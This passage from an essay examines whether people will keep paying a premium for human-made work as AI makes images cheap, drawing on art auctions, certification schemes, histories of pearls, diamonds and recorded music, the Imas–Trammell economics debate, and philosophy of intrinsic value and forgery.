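At auctions, by contrast, some AI works have sold for far more than their estimates. In October 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a blurry portrait of an imaginary man, for $432,500, about 43 times its top estimate of $10,000. A French collective called Obvious had made it by training a program on old portraits. In November 2024 Sotheby's sold a portrait of the mathematician Alan Turing, credited to a humanoid robot called Ai-Da, for $1,084,800, about six times its top estimate of $180,000.

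Christie's then held an auction devoted entirely to AI art, *Augmented Intelligence*, in February and March 2025, which made $728,784 from 34 lots. Whether it was a success is disputed. The Art Newspaper gave its low estimate as $600,000, while HENI's *Refik Anadol Leads Christie's Online $728,800 'Augmented Intelligence' Auction* (2025) gave $806,100. The total includes the buyer's fees but both estimates exclude them, so comparing them makes the sale look better than it was.

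*Machine Hallucinations – ISS Dreams – A*, an animation by the well-known digital artist Refik Anadol, sold for $277,200, or 38% of the auction's total. HENI counted 28 works sold, so the other 27 averaged less than $17,000. Fourteen of the 34 lots drew no qualifying bid or sold for less than the minimum estimate, according to Gulf News' *Christie's first AI art auction sees hits... and plenty of misses*. One of these was a work by Pindar Van Arman that had been expected to be a highlight. But a pair of works by Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst sold for $94,500, more than the high estimate, according to Artdaily's *Augmented Intelligence totals $728,784 at Christie's* (2025).

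These prices are weak evidence of what ordinary AI images are worth. *Edmond de Belamy* was the first work of its kind at a major auction house, and Ai-Da's portrait was promoted as the first by a humanoid robot, distinctions that later works can't share. Both sales got enormous publicity, and so did *Augmented Intelligence*, partly because thousands of artists signed a letter asking Christie's to cancel it. The high bidders may have valued the works' place in history more than the images themselves. Obvious made *Edmond de Belamy* using code that a teenage programmer, Robbie Barrat, had put online for free, so anyone with the skill to run it could have made similar portraits.

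These works also had human artists behind them. A Christie's spokesperson told The Art Newspaper that every artist in the 2025 sale already had a strong practice and was using AI "to enhance their bodies of work". Ai-Da was the project of a British gallery owner, Aidan Meller, and a team of engineers. Buyers of an Anadol know whose work it is, so it is more like a photograph by a famous photographer than an anonymous picture from an image generator. An auction price depends on the two people willing to pay the most, so a work can sell for a high price even if everyone else thinks it is worthless.

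### What an artist's name is worth

The price of an old painting can depend heavily on who is thought to have painted it, even when the picture stays the same. Auction catalogues use a graded set of terms for this. "Attributed to Rembrandt" means Rembrandt probably painted it. "Workshop of Rembrandt" means someone in his studio did, perhaps under his supervision, and "circle of Rembrandt" means someone close to him or influenced by him did. Each step away from the master usually lowers the price.

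*The Adoration of the Kings* has been sold at two of these steps. In 2021 Christie's in Amsterdam offered it as "circle of Rembrandt" with an estimate of €10,000 to €15,000. It sold for €860,000, then about $1 million, evidently because some bidders suspected the cataloguers were wrong. After further research, Sotheby's sold it as a Rembrandt in December 2023 for about $13.8 million. The new attribution multiplied the price by about 14, but this understates the value of the name, because the 2021 price already reflected the chance that Rembrandt had painted it. The final price was about 800 times the top of the original estimate, which is closer to what the painting would fetch if everyone were sure that Rembrandt hadn't painted it.

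Part of that increase reflects exclusivity and the chance to resell, as with the Banksy canvases from the street stall, so the *d* term in the earlier model doesn't account for all of it.

In *Biased Auctioneers*, Aubry, Kräussl, Manso and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to predict auction prices for about a million paintings from photographs of the works and non-visual details such as the artist and the size. Most of the network's predictive power came from the non-visual details. The photographs' contribution doesn't purely reflect how good the paintings look, because a program can partly recognise the artist from the style.

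These discounts measure the premium collectors pay for the work of a particular person. They are often taken as evidence that people will pay for human work in an age of AI, but that is a broader claim. A picture by Rembrandt's assistants also took human effort and may be centuries old, yet it sells for a fraction of the price of a Rembrandt. An unknown illustrator competing with an image generator can't count on getting any of that premium.

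### Did AI revive the art market in 2026?

*Christie’s and Sotheby’s 2026 half year results* (Brady, 2026) reports that auction sales in the first half of 2026 rose by 71% at Christie's, to $3.5 billion, and by 59% at Sotheby's, to $3.4 billion. The timing of this growth doesn't fit well with the idea that AI images are driving collectors to things that AI can't make more of. Image generators came into wide use in 2022, and the art market shrank in 2023 and again in 2024, so any such effect was slow to appear.

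A more direct cause of the rise is that several owners of great collections died or decided to sell. At Christie's, the collection of the publisher S.I. Newhouse made $630.8 million, including $181.2 million for a Jackson Pollock. At Sotheby's, the Joe Lewis and Robert Mnuchin collections together made about $579 million. Each house's total from these collections equals a little under half of its increase over 2025. This comparison overstates their contribution, since some large collections were sold in 2025 too, but a few collections clearly made a big difference. *From Poussin to Pokémon* (Reyburn, 2026) cites figures from the analysts ArtTactic showing that single-owner sales made up 32% of the value of fine art auctions at the three largest houses.

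The rich also had more to spend. *Forbes* counted a record 3,428 billionaires in March 2026, 400 more than the year before, and Reyburn attributes much of the new wealth to soaring technology shares. So AI may well have helped the art market by enriching the people who buy Pollocks, but the same wealth from oil would have had the same effect.

Reyburn argues that the super-rich are moving from fine art to luxury goods and collectibles. A Pokémon card sold for $16.5 million, and sales at Heritage, an auctioneer that specialises in collectibles, rose by 47%. If he is right, buyers want rare things but not especially things made by an artist, since a factory printed the card. The evidence is mixed. Luxury sales at Christie's grew by 15% in the first half of 2026, while sales of 20th- and 21st-century art grew by 79%.

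The best support for the AI explanation comes from watches. Josh Pullan, the head of luxury at Sotheby's, told Brady that there was "a long-term shift toward craftsmanship, rarity, and horological excellence", with growing demand for small independent makers. But he sells watches, so he has a financial interest in saying this. Accurate machine-made watches have also been cheap for about half a century, and image generators haven't made them cheaper.

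Living artists mostly haven't seen the gains one might expect if collectors were turning to human work because of AI. New York's November auctions had made over $2.1 billion when *A spate of auction records can't conceal a soft market* (Brady, 2026) described the contemporary market as still depressed. A Van Gogh sold for a record $190.4 million in the same week. Christie's sale of 21st-century art made $117.7 million before fees, below the expected $126 million to $192 million, according to *Christie's tepid 21st-century sale caps week of blockbuster auctions in New York* (Tully, 2026). About 59% of the lots had guarantees, meaning the auction house or an outside backer had promised in advance to pay a minimum price. Without them, more lots might have gone unsold.

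Buyers at Christie's rarely suspect that a living painter's canvas was made with AI, so the certainty that a Van Gogh wasn't is probably not why they prefer old paintings. A proper test of the AI explanation would compare living artists whose style image generators imitate easily with similar artists whose work they imitate badly, such as stone sculptors, and check whether the two groups' prices diverged after 2022. Auction totals can't show this because they combine both groups' sales and also depend on which estates come up for sale, on guarantees and on the stock market.

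### Proving that a person made it

Artists can lose the human premium if they can't prove that their work is human. Suppose a buyer would pay $30 for a print by a person and $20 for the same print by AI, but all sellers describe their prints as handmade. If the buyer thinks half the sellers are lying, she will pay only $25. An artist who needs $27 to cover her time then stops selling, so a larger share of the remaining sellers are lying, and the price falls further towards $20. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the used-car trade. If prints could be certified as human-made, and nine in ten certificates were correct, the buyer would offer $29 for a certified print and the artist could keep selling.

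Several organisations now offer something like this:

- The Authors Guild, an American writers' association, launched a "Human Authored" mark for books in 2025. Writers may use AI for minor tasks such as checking spelling, and they sign a declaration that they wrote the text themselves.
- Not By AI offers badges to websites and artists who judge that people made at least 90% of their content.
- Books By People, in Britain, certifies publishers instead of individual writers.
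- Content Credentials, a technical standard, attaches a signed record to a file that shows which camera or program produced it and how it was later edited.

The first two rely mainly on honesty. The Guild owns its mark and can take legal action against someone who misuses it, but it would first have to discover the misuse, and a finished manuscript doesn't show who wrote it. Signed records are harder to fake, but they are easy to remove, so a missing record doesn't show how a picture was made. Nor does a valid record prove that a picture shows a real scene, because a camera can accurately certify that it took a photograph of a screen showing an AI image. In 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture the camera hadn't taken.

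The alternative is to label AI work and let buyers assume that the rest is human. The stock image site does this by requiring sellers to disclose AI, checking uploads, and suspending anyone it catches lying. Goldberg and Lam think the labels are reliable partly because all pictures cost the same, so a seller gains little by passing off an AI image as a photograph. In markets where buyers pay a premium for human work, sellers have more to gain by lying, so the checks have to be stricter as the premium rises.

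Deezer relies on software that detects AI music instead. Any such software makes some mistakes, and even a low error rate affects many songs. If a service received 90,000 human-made tracks in a day, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would label 900 as AI-made. The origin of physical goods is somewhat easier to verify than that of a text file, which has no physical history to inspect. A buyer can visit a potter's studio, and laboratories can tell a mined diamond from a grown one.

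Certifiers also have to decide what counts as human. In the Deezer-Ipsos survey that Wendel reports, 54% of respondents thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, but 45% thought it acceptable for the artist to use AI to produce, mix or master one. A certifier with a single badge has to draw the line somewhere between the two. Wherever the line is, some buyers will pay extra for a work they would consider partly machine-made if they had seen it being made.

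## Where did spending go when earlier technologies made scarce things cheap?

Image generators have been in wide use for only about four years, too short a time to show how buyers will end up spending their money. Photography, pearl farming, diamond growing and sound recording have longer histories. Each gave people a cheap version of something scarce, but how the sellers of the originals fared varied widely from case to case.

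### Portraits after the camera

Before Louis Daguerre's photographic process became public in 1839, anyone who wanted a likeness had to pay someone to draw or paint it. Many portrait painters then lost their livelihoods, Imas writes in *Someday we will all be artists*, and by the 1850s Paris studios were producing thousands of photographic portraits a year. In 1854 the photographer André Disdéri patented a way to put several small portraits on one plate. He sold a dozen for 20 francs, when a single large photograph had cost 50 francs or more. Painters of miniatures suffered most, because people bought miniatures for much the same reasons as photographs. The Royal Academy in London exhibited about 300 miniatures in 1830 and only about 30 in 1870.

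Large painted portraits survived photography as a luxury. Around 1900 John Singer Sargent could charge about 1,000 guineas for a full-length portrait, though a photographer could record the sitter's face more accurately for a tiny fraction of the price.

Other painters turned to things a camera couldn't do. The Impressionists tried to paint the experience of seeing, such as how light on a haystack changes between dawn and dusk, and later movements went further from realism. Imas expects AI to push artists in new directions in the same way. It is hard to say how much of the change the camera caused, because paint in tubes and the railways also contributed by making it easier to work outdoors. Miniaturists who lost their work didn't benefit from Monet's success. Early cameras also had obvious limits, such as the lack of colour, so painters could see what to try instead. Image generators can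 imitate an Impressionist as easily as a photograph, so today's painters can't avoid competing with them just by changing style.

### Natural pearls

Natural pearls form by chance, and divers had to open many oysters to find a good one. In 1917 the jeweller Pierre Cartier bought a mansion on Fifth Avenue in New York for $100 and a double-strand pearl necklace valued at $1 million. By then Japanese inventors had learned to make oysters grow round pearls, and Kokichi Mikimoto, the best known of them, had built a business on the technique. Cultured pearls reached Europe in quantity around 1920, and by 1935 Japan had some 350 pearl farms producing about 10 million pearls a year. Cartier's necklace sold at auction in 1957 for about $150,000, and the dollar had lost more than half its buying power since 1917.

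Natural pearls lost most of their market value after cultured pearls came onto the market, even though experts could tell the two kinds apart. London's jewellery trade set up a laboratory in 1925 largely to do this, and X-rays can reveal the bead at the centre of a cultured pearl. Cultured pearls don't explain the whole fall, because the Depression hurt sales of all luxuries.

Natural pearls probably lost value because people couldn't tell them from cultured ones without an X-ray. Once cultured pearls were common, a woman wearing natural ones looked no richer than her neighbour, so a buyer who wanted to impress people had little reason to pay more. Some natural pearls have become very expensive again. In 2018 a natural pearl pendant that had belonged to Marie Antoinette sold for about $36 million, but the bidders were also paying for its famous owner, so the sale is weak evidence about pearls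 with no such history.

### Diamonds

Laboratory-grown diamonds are chemically and physically identical to mined ones. In 2026 the average one-carat lab-grown diamond cost $792 in shops, while an equivalent natural one cost $4,661, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Lab-grown diamond prices plunge 96% as global production surges*. Factories, most of them in China and India, made about 6 million carats of jewellery-quality stones in 2020 and more than 60 million in 2025.

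A buyer therefore pays nearly six times as much for a natural stone. The extra $3,869 buys nothing she can see, so in terms of the earlier model it must pay for exclusivity, provenance and any hope of reselling the stone. But natural diamonds have also become much cheaper, so the ratio overstates how well provenance has held its value. *Diamonds may not be forever, at least in value terms* (Randall, 2026) reports that their prices have fallen 51% from their post-pandemic peak. The ratio is so high because lab-grown prices fell even faster. They were already down 74% from 2020 by January 2025 (Fortune, 2025) and were still falling in mid-2026, though more slowly (JCK, *Lab-Grown Diamond Prices Show Signs of Stabilizing*, 2026).

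Natural diamonds lost value partly because of competition from lab-grown stones, but Fortune also mentions inflation, fewer marriage proposals since the pandemic and weaker demand in China. IDEX's *Are Diamond Prices Really Rising?* reports that the mining company De Beers sold its rough diamonds for an average of $105 a carat in the first half of 2026, down 32%. The company's price index fell by only 16%, so part of the drop probably came from selling a cheaper mix of stones. The article also quotes a claim by De Beers's chief executive, Al Cook, that prices have since begun to rise. Cook has a commercial interest in that claim, but he also points out that old mines are closing and supply is shrinking by more than 10%, which should support prices.

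Small and ordinary natural diamonds face the most competition, while larger, higher-quality ones have held up better, according to Diamond World's *Diamond Market Splits as Mid-Tier Natural Stones Face Pressure* (2026). This may be because ordinary stones no longer impress people. The insurer BriteCo found lab-grown centre stones in 51% of newly appraised engagement rings in 2026, as reported in Local News 8's *Lab-grown diamonds reach 51% of new engagement rings in 2026* (2026), so a one-carat diamond no longer shows that someone spent thousands of dollars.

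### Live music after recording

Recording destroyed many musicians' jobs. After films with sound arrived in 1927, about 20,000 Americans who had accompanied silent films lost that work within a few years. Audiences had come for the film, and a recorded soundtrack suited them just as well.

Concerts did much better. In 2025 a record 159 million people went to shows by the promoter Live Nation, and its revenue passed $25 billion, according to Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) in *AI doesn’t end scarcity. It relocates it*. They link these figures to AI, arguing that the price of attending one-off events has risen as machine-made output has become nearly free. But concert prices were rising long before generative AI. The economist Alan Krueger calculated that the average American ticket price rose by nearly 400% between 1981 and 2012, while overall consumer prices rose by 150%.

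The spread of free music files is a closer precedent for AI than the phonograph, because it made recordings cost almost nothing within a few years. American revenue from recorded music fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in 2014, while concert ticket prices kept rising. Some of the money people saved on albums may have gone to concerts. Musicians also had more reason to tour and charge more once albums earned them less. But the gains went mostly to stars. Krueger found that the top 1% of performers increased their share of concert revenue from 26% in 1982 to 56% in 2003.

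### Why some originals kept their price

| Original | Could the buyer verify it? | Could other people see the difference? | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painted portraits | Yes, at a glance | Yes | Miniatures nearly disappeared, but large portraits survived as a luxury |
| Natural pearls | Yes, with a laboratory test | No | Lost most of their price, except for some historic pieces |
| Mined diamonds | Yes, with a laboratory test | No | Lost about half their price, but still cost far more than lab-grown ones |
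| Live music | Yes, by being there | Yes | Cinema musicians lost their jobs, but concert tickets rose in price |

Buyers could verify the original in all four cases, so verification doesn't explain why concerts thrived while the pearl market crashed. It may still be necessary, since nobody would pay six times as much for a mined diamond without a way to know it was mined.

The outcomes more closely match whether other people could tell the original from its substitute. A visitor can tell an oil portrait from a photograph, so a portrait could still display its owner's wealth. Pearls and ordinary diamonds, which are harder to tell from their substitutes, lost much of that use. Miniatures are an exception, because anyone could tell them from photographs, yet they disappeared. Most customers had apparently wanted a likeness to keep or give away, and a photograph was a better likeness.

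Where spending went also depended on whether the makers could offer something new. Painters could change their subjects and musicians could put on bigger shows, but pearl divers had no way to improve a pearl. Recordings also helped sell concerts, because people want to hear songs they already love. Owning a cultured pearl necklace gave people no similar reason to buy a natural one.

By these standards, an illustrator selling digital pictures is in a worse position than a pearl dealer was, because even a laboratory can't reliably tell who made the pictures. A singer performing to a live audience is much safer. But four cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since wars, fashions and recessions affected all of them.

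### Income elasticity and the relational sector

Each of these histories follows one good, so they don't show what people would do with the money they saved if machines made most things cheap at once. Imas thinks they would spend more of it on what he calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services whose value depends partly on the human who provides them. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as art and crafts. Such work already employs nearly 50 million people in the United States.

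His opening example is Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with more automation and fewer workers, decided this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas. One company's change of plan proves little, but his main argument is about income elasticity, the percentage by which spending on a good rises when income rises by one per cent. As people get richer, they spend a growing share of their budget on goods with an elasticity above 1 and a shrinking share on goods with an elasticity below 1, though they may still buy more of the latter.

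Suppose a household has $100 a day. It spends $80 on factory goods and $20 on human services, which have an income elasticity of 1.5. If prices stay the same, the household's spending follows this formula:

**spending on human services = $20 × (income ÷ $100)^1.5**

| Daily income | Human services | Factory goods | Share spent on human services |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $20 | $80 | 20% |
| $400 | $160 | $240 | 40% |
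| $900 | $540 | $360 | 60% |

The household buys more of both, but human services rise from a fifth of its budget to more than half. The elasticity can't stay at 1.5 forever, because at $2,500 a day the household would spend its entire budget on human services.

Imas believes that relational goods have an especially high income elasticity because people want some of them for status or exclusivity. A person can get enough food but may never satisfy a wish to have more than the neighbours. His experiments with Madarász and Mandel provide evidence that people value exclusivity, but they didn't test whether this taste grows with income, as his argument assumes.

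### What the spending data show

Economists have studied a similar shift, when workers moved from farms to factories and then to services. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and less than 2% do now. One possible cause is a price effect. Farming became more productive, so food became cheaper relative to haircuts, but people didn't buy enough extra food to keep their total spending on it from falling. The other possible cause is an income effect, in which people want a different mix of things as they get richer, even when relative prices stay the same.

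*Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2015) used data from 39 countries since the Second World War to separate income effects from price effects. A 2019 revision attributes over 75% of the shift to income effects, the figure Imas cites. A 2020 draft changed this to over 73%. Price effects alone accounted for 27% of the predicted change in service employment relative to manufacturing within countries, and for only 2% of the change in farming relative to manufacturing. The 73% is what remains after subtracting the larger figure from 100%. The abstract of the version published in 2021 says only that income effects explain "the bulk" of the shift.

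Other methods give smaller estimates. Comin and colleagues note that the economist Timo Boppart found income and price effects to be about equally important in the United States. They think his result differs from theirs partly because he combined farming with manufacturing, and partly because he let people's response to prices change as the economy grew.

Comin and colleagues estimated that when the average American household's income rises by 1%, its spending rises by 0.37% on agricultural goods, 0.83% on manufactured goods and 1.20% on services. These elasticities depend on how rich people are. In 2000, manufactured goods were a luxury in Tanzania, with an elasticity of 1.15, but a necessity in the Netherlands, at 0.95. Dutch spending on services had an elasticity of 1.04, so it grew only slightly faster than income. Human services could also stop being a luxury once people spend most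 of their money on them.

The larger problem for Imas's argument is that "services" covers banks and phone companies as well as nurseries. Even where a person provided the service, customers often had no alternative. The growth of services doesn't show whether a family that hired a nurse in 1970 wanted a human being or just competent care that no machine could give.

In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, Hubmer (2023) worked out how much of the spending on each American product ends up as pay for workers, including those at suppliers, and matched this with what households bought. Richer households spent a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive products. In a 2018 draft, Hubmer put the gap between households at the 90th and 10th percentiles of income at 6 to 8 percentage points, about as large as the whole recent fall in labour's share of American income.

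People don't always value labour-intensive products for the human touch. Hotel guests pay for cleaners whom most of them never meet and might happily replace with robots. College is also labour-intensive, but it is partly a positional good. Hubmer also found that growth raised labour's share of income through this spending pattern, while cheaper machinery lowered it. The two effects roughly balanced until the early 1980s, when machinery prices began to fall faster and labour's share started to decline.

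### Trammell's objection

In March 2026 the economist Philip Trammell argued, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), that a taste for human work probably won't keep labour's share of income high. He began by showing how it could. Let *K* be the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of goods that only people can provide, such as concerts by human musicians. A person's satisfaction is:

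**u = 10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)**

Machine goods can give her up to 10 units of satisfaction and human goods only 1, so she has no special preference for human work. But each extra machine good adds less satisfaction than the one before. If *L* stays at 1 and prices match what one more unit of each good is worth to her, human goods take 9% of her spending when *K* is 1, 52% when *K* is 5, and 99% when *K* is 10. Machine goods become so plentiful that one more is worth almost nothing to her, while human goods remain scarce.

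Trammell thinks this reasoning fails because people keep inventing new goods. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 who notice that herders keep getting better at producing horses, cheese and yurts, while singers can't produce more songs per hour. Using the same formula, they would predict that people will eventually spend nearly everything on songs. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on songs by comparison. Cars and phones were invented, and no number of horses could have replaced them. The arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of the United States economy, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%.

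In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell wrote that the rich have probably spent a larger share of their money on human-made goods than the poor since the Dark Ages. Societies have since become hundreds of times richer, yet the share they spend on human performers is close to zero. So comparing rich and poor people in the same period may poorly predict what everyone will buy when they are richer, because both groups choose from the same goods and technology changes which goods are available.

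When the income of the household in the earlier example rises from $100 to $400, it spends $160 on human services, or 40% of its budget. If a new machine-made entertainment then draws away $80 of that, the share falls back to its original 20%. This happens even though the elasticity of human services was 1.5 while the choice of goods stayed the same.

Trammell compares human work to a brand. Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today, though no other company could legally sell the same drink. Competitors only needed to offer other drinks that people liked. He also points out that human services take up time. Someone who prefers driverless taxis might refuse a ride with a human driver even if it were free, and people who spend an evening at the theatre give up the chance to do something more exciting. The concert boom counts somewhat against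 this, since people with unlimited free music at home still gave up evenings and paid a lot to hear it live.

### Imas's answer

Imas replied that performers are a poor measure of the relational sector, because it consists mostly of care, education, hospitality and similar work. He expects machines to take over the impersonal parts of these jobs, leaving the personal parts as the main thing customers pay for. He also thinks today's rich are a better guide than medieval lords, who had no cheap machine-made substitutes for a craftsman's work. Today's rich do have them, and still spend more on services with a strong human element. Imas argues that most customers of the artisans whom factories put out of business were too poor to pay extra for handwork, but that richer customers in future needn't be.

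Trammell accepts that relational spending may have risen over time if medicine and coffee shops count as partly relational. Much of the dispute is therefore about how to classify such services. Imas's broad category makes the relational sector large, but most patients go to a doctor mainly to get well. If a machine could treat them equally well, some of that spending would turn out to have been for the treatment rather than for a human doctor.

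The two economists also ask somewhat different questions. Trammell asks what share of income will go to workers in the very long run. Imas allows that this share may fall, and claims only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of rich economies. Consumers could spend more of their money on human services while the owners of machines took a growing share of income.

His argument also assumes that most people will get richer. If the gains from AI go to a small group, the income effect would apply only to that group. A 2026 column in The Irish Times points out that many workers could then end up competing to please a few wealthy customers.

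### What evidence would decide between them?

The most useful observations would come from services where a machine does the job as well as a person and customers can choose either. Driverless taxis are an early example, and tutoring or routine therapy may follow. If Imas is right, richer customers will more often pay extra for the human version, and will keep doing so once the machine is no longer a novelty. If customers at every income level come to choose the machine, they probably didn't much care who provided the lift or the lesson.

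Economists could also compare households with the same real income across several decades. If new goods draw money away from human services, a household on $100,000 in 2040 should spend a smaller share of its income on those services than a household with the same buying power did in 2025. If Imas is right, the share should hold steady or rise, because the new goods will include plenty of human services.

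Hubmer has made a rough version of this comparison. At any given level of real income, the share of American households' spending that ended up as pay for workers fell between the 1980s and the early 2010s. Most of the fall came from companies using less labour to make the same kinds of products, and only a little from households switching to other products, so it supports Trammell less than it seems to. A better test would separate work that customers value because a person does it from work they would be glad to see automated, but existing spending surveys don't make that distinction.

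Counting jobs won't settle the question either. The number of nurses and teachers could keep growing because people want human care and teaching, or just because nobody has yet built machines that do these jobs well.

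## Can scarcity or effort make something good for its own sake?

Experiments, sales and spending data show what people value, but philosophers also ask whether people have good reason to value it. People could pay extra for human work for centuries and still be wrong to care whether a human did it. If rarity, a certain history or great effort can't make a thing better, then a person who won't swap an original for a perfect copy is making a mistake, though perhaps a harmless one.

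### Imagining a thing alone

The English philosopher G. E. Moore (1873–1958) thought that a thing's value for its own sake depends only on what it is like in itself, regardless of anything outside it. To judge this value, he proposed imagining the thing "in absolute isolation" and asking whether its existence would still be good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* explains how this method can test the view that only pleasure is good. Moore found that view absurd because it implies that a world with only pleasure is better than one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and beauty.

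Rarity, exclusivity, provenance and a maker's effort all depend on a thing's relations to something else, such as other copies, other people or a past event. On Moore's view, none of them can make an object good for its own sake. He also held that two things exactly alike must be equally good for their own sake, so a perfect copy of a Vermeer would be as good in this sense as the original. The original could still be worth more as a means, for instance as evidence of how Vermeer worked.

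In *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that philosophers often confuse two distinctions. One is between the value a thing has in itself and the value it has because of its relations to other things. The other is between valuing a thing as an end and valuing it as a means. If the two distinctions are different, people can value something as an end because of its relations to other things. Korsgaard's example is a mink coat. Nobody would care about coats if people didn't feel the cold, but someone who longs for a mink won't accept a warmer plastic parka instead.

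Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, took a similar view. He gave the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, which declared enslaved people in the rebelling Southern states free. Kagan suggested that the world is richer because the pen still exists, even though it has already served its purpose. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, added the example of a dress that had belonged to Princess Diana. Her admirers wouldn't value a physically identical dress in the same way if she had never owned it.

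One objection is that Diana's dress is only a means of feeling connected to her. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen agree that a wish for connection may explain why people came to value the dress, but they don't think people who idolise her see it as merely useful. They compare the dress to a wilderness that people value because no human has touched it, and would still value if they could never go there.

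These examples show that the idea of final value based on history or rarity makes sense, but not that anything has such value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen explicitly leave that question open.

### Things and facts about things

A defender of Moore can reinterpret the examples. Perhaps the fact that a dress of Diana's exists is good for its own sake, rather than the dress itself. Diana is part of that fact, though not of the dress, so the fact's value still depends only on what it contains. W. D. Ross, a younger contemporary of Moore, held that only facts can have this kind of value.

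Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think the existence of the wilderness is good only because the wilderness itself is valuable, not the other way around. They also ask whether the good fact is supposed to be that the dress exists, that it goes on existing, or just that nobody deliberately destroys it. Someone can want to preserve the dress without thinking that it makes the world better. People respond to value by cherishing and protecting things, as well as by bringing about more of it. If bringing about more value were the only proper response, only facts could have value, because facts are what people bring about.

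Persson (2001) replied in *Tings förhållande till värden* that neither value comes first, because the value of the wilderness and the value of its existence both come from the same properties, such as its being untouched. This seems right, but it hardly affects whether a copy can replace an original. On either view, the original's history contributes to something good for its own sake, and the copy lacks that history.

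Tucker's *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* raises a more serious problem. Kagan thinks the pen is good for its own sake because it was once the means to a great good. But a means gets its value only from the value of what it leads to, and Tucker argues that this rules out final value on all the usual definitions. The same goes for the dress, because its value would change if Diana had been a villain. Tucker concludes that these objects have sentimental value, which exists for particular people because of their feelings and is neither instrumental nor final.

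The disagreement is partly about the term "final value". Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen accept that one thing's final value can come from the importance of another. Tucker doesn't think sentimental value is trivial or mistaken. A woman who keeps the scarf her father knitted needn't believe that the world would be worse without it. She can have good reason to keep it even if a stranger has good reason to give it away.

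Rarity is harder to defend as a source of final value. The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley pointed out that a post office could destroy a rare stamp's value by printing a few hundred million more, without changing the stamp itself. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that this counts against rarity only if one already accepts Moore's view. But they also discuss the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's question of why rarity should make a stamp good for its own sake when other relational properties, such as helping people to communicate, do not. They call this a fair worry and leave it unanswered.

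Persson adds that rarity seems to make good things better but doesn't make bad things worse. A hideous patch of clear-cut forest is no worse for being the only one. He thinks this makes sense if objects are valuable only as sources of experience. If only one object provides a good experience, everyone who wants that experience has to go to it, so the object matters more. Being the only source of a bad experience doesn't make an object matter more, because people don't seek that experience out.

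Rarity may only add to value that a thing already has for some other reason. One of Napoleon's hats matters more if few of them survive, but a hat that nobody has any other reason to care about doesn't become valuable by being the only one of its kind. If so, rarity can't make an AI-generated image valuable unless the image is already worth something for another reason.

### Whether a perfect fake is worse art

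In 1937 the Boymans Museum in Rotterdam unveiled *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, which a leading authority on Dutch art called Vermeer's masterpiece. It was actually painted by Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter. Dutton's *Artistic Crimes* describes how he used badger-hair brushes, crushed his own lapis lazuli for pigment and collected old canvases. He confessed only after the Second World War, when he was in trouble for selling a supposed national treasure to the Nazi leader Hermann Göring. The confession didn't change how the picture looked, so philosophers have asked whether it made the picture any worse.

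Alfred Lessing argued in 1965 that a twentieth-century forgery of a Vermeer was just as beautiful after it was exposed as before. It lacked originality, because painting like Vermeer was new in the seventeenth century but not in the twentieth. Irvin (2007), in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, gives two objections to the idea that this explains what is wrong with forgery. If Georges Braque had passed off one of his own Cubist paintings as a Picasso, it would have been a forgery even though the style was still new. And some contemporary artists openly borrow old styles without forging anything.

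The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a different answer in 1968. Suppose a viewer can't tell an original from a fake but knows from laboratory tests which is which. Goodman thought this knowledge already makes an aesthetic difference, because it affects how she should look at the two pictures. She now has a reason to search for differences, and may learn to see them. But Goodman explicitly denied arguing that fakes are worse. His reasoning also applies only where there may be a difference to find. Two copies of a digital image can be identical bit for bit, so practice won't help anyone tell them apart.

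Dutton argued that every work of art is partly a performance, even when nobody sees the artist at work. He imagined a listener who is thrilled by a recording of Liszt's piano studies, then learns that the pianist played at practice speed and engineers sped up the tape. The sound is the same, but the listener had admired what he thought the pianist had done. Dutton saw forgery as one case of a wider wrong, misrepresenting what someone achieved. If listeners knew about the engineers' role, they could admire the engineering instead.

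On this view, passing off an AI image as a painting is wrong in much the same way as forgery, even if the image copies nobody. Labelling the image honestly avoids this wrong, but viewers still have less of the artist's own achievement to admire. Kendall Walton made a similar point in response to an early draft of Dutton's paper. He said that a believer may see the hand of God in the Grand Canyon, but that creating it would have been "too easy to be impressive" for an all-powerful God.

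Dutton's theory doesn't support valuing a work more for every extra hour spent on it. Van Meegeren went to enormous trouble to forge a Vermeer, but his effort didn't make the picture a Vermeer. Irvin imagines a painter who is losing her sight, works through a small magnifying glass and has to remember the details she can't see. If two parts of the painting don't match in style, her difficulty explains the flaw but doesn't remove it. We may admire her more, but Irvin doubts that we should think the painting is better.

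Dutton's theory also doesn't justify the full amount that a famous name adds to a work's price, because it gives a better reason to care whether a person made the work than to care which person did. Dutton accepted that some stanzas of Keats wouldn't need to be reappraised much if Shelley turned out to have written them, because the achievement would be much the same. Similarly, a painting by a gifted pupil of Rembrandt may be almost as great an achievement as one by Rembrandt. If so, most of the difference in price comes from other things, such as fame and the chance to resell.

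### The value of difficulty

Even a strict follower of Moore could accept that effort can make an activity good for its own sake, because the difficulty of climbing a mountain is part of the climb. On Moore's view, effort can't do the same for an object such as a painting, because the painting's history lies outside it.

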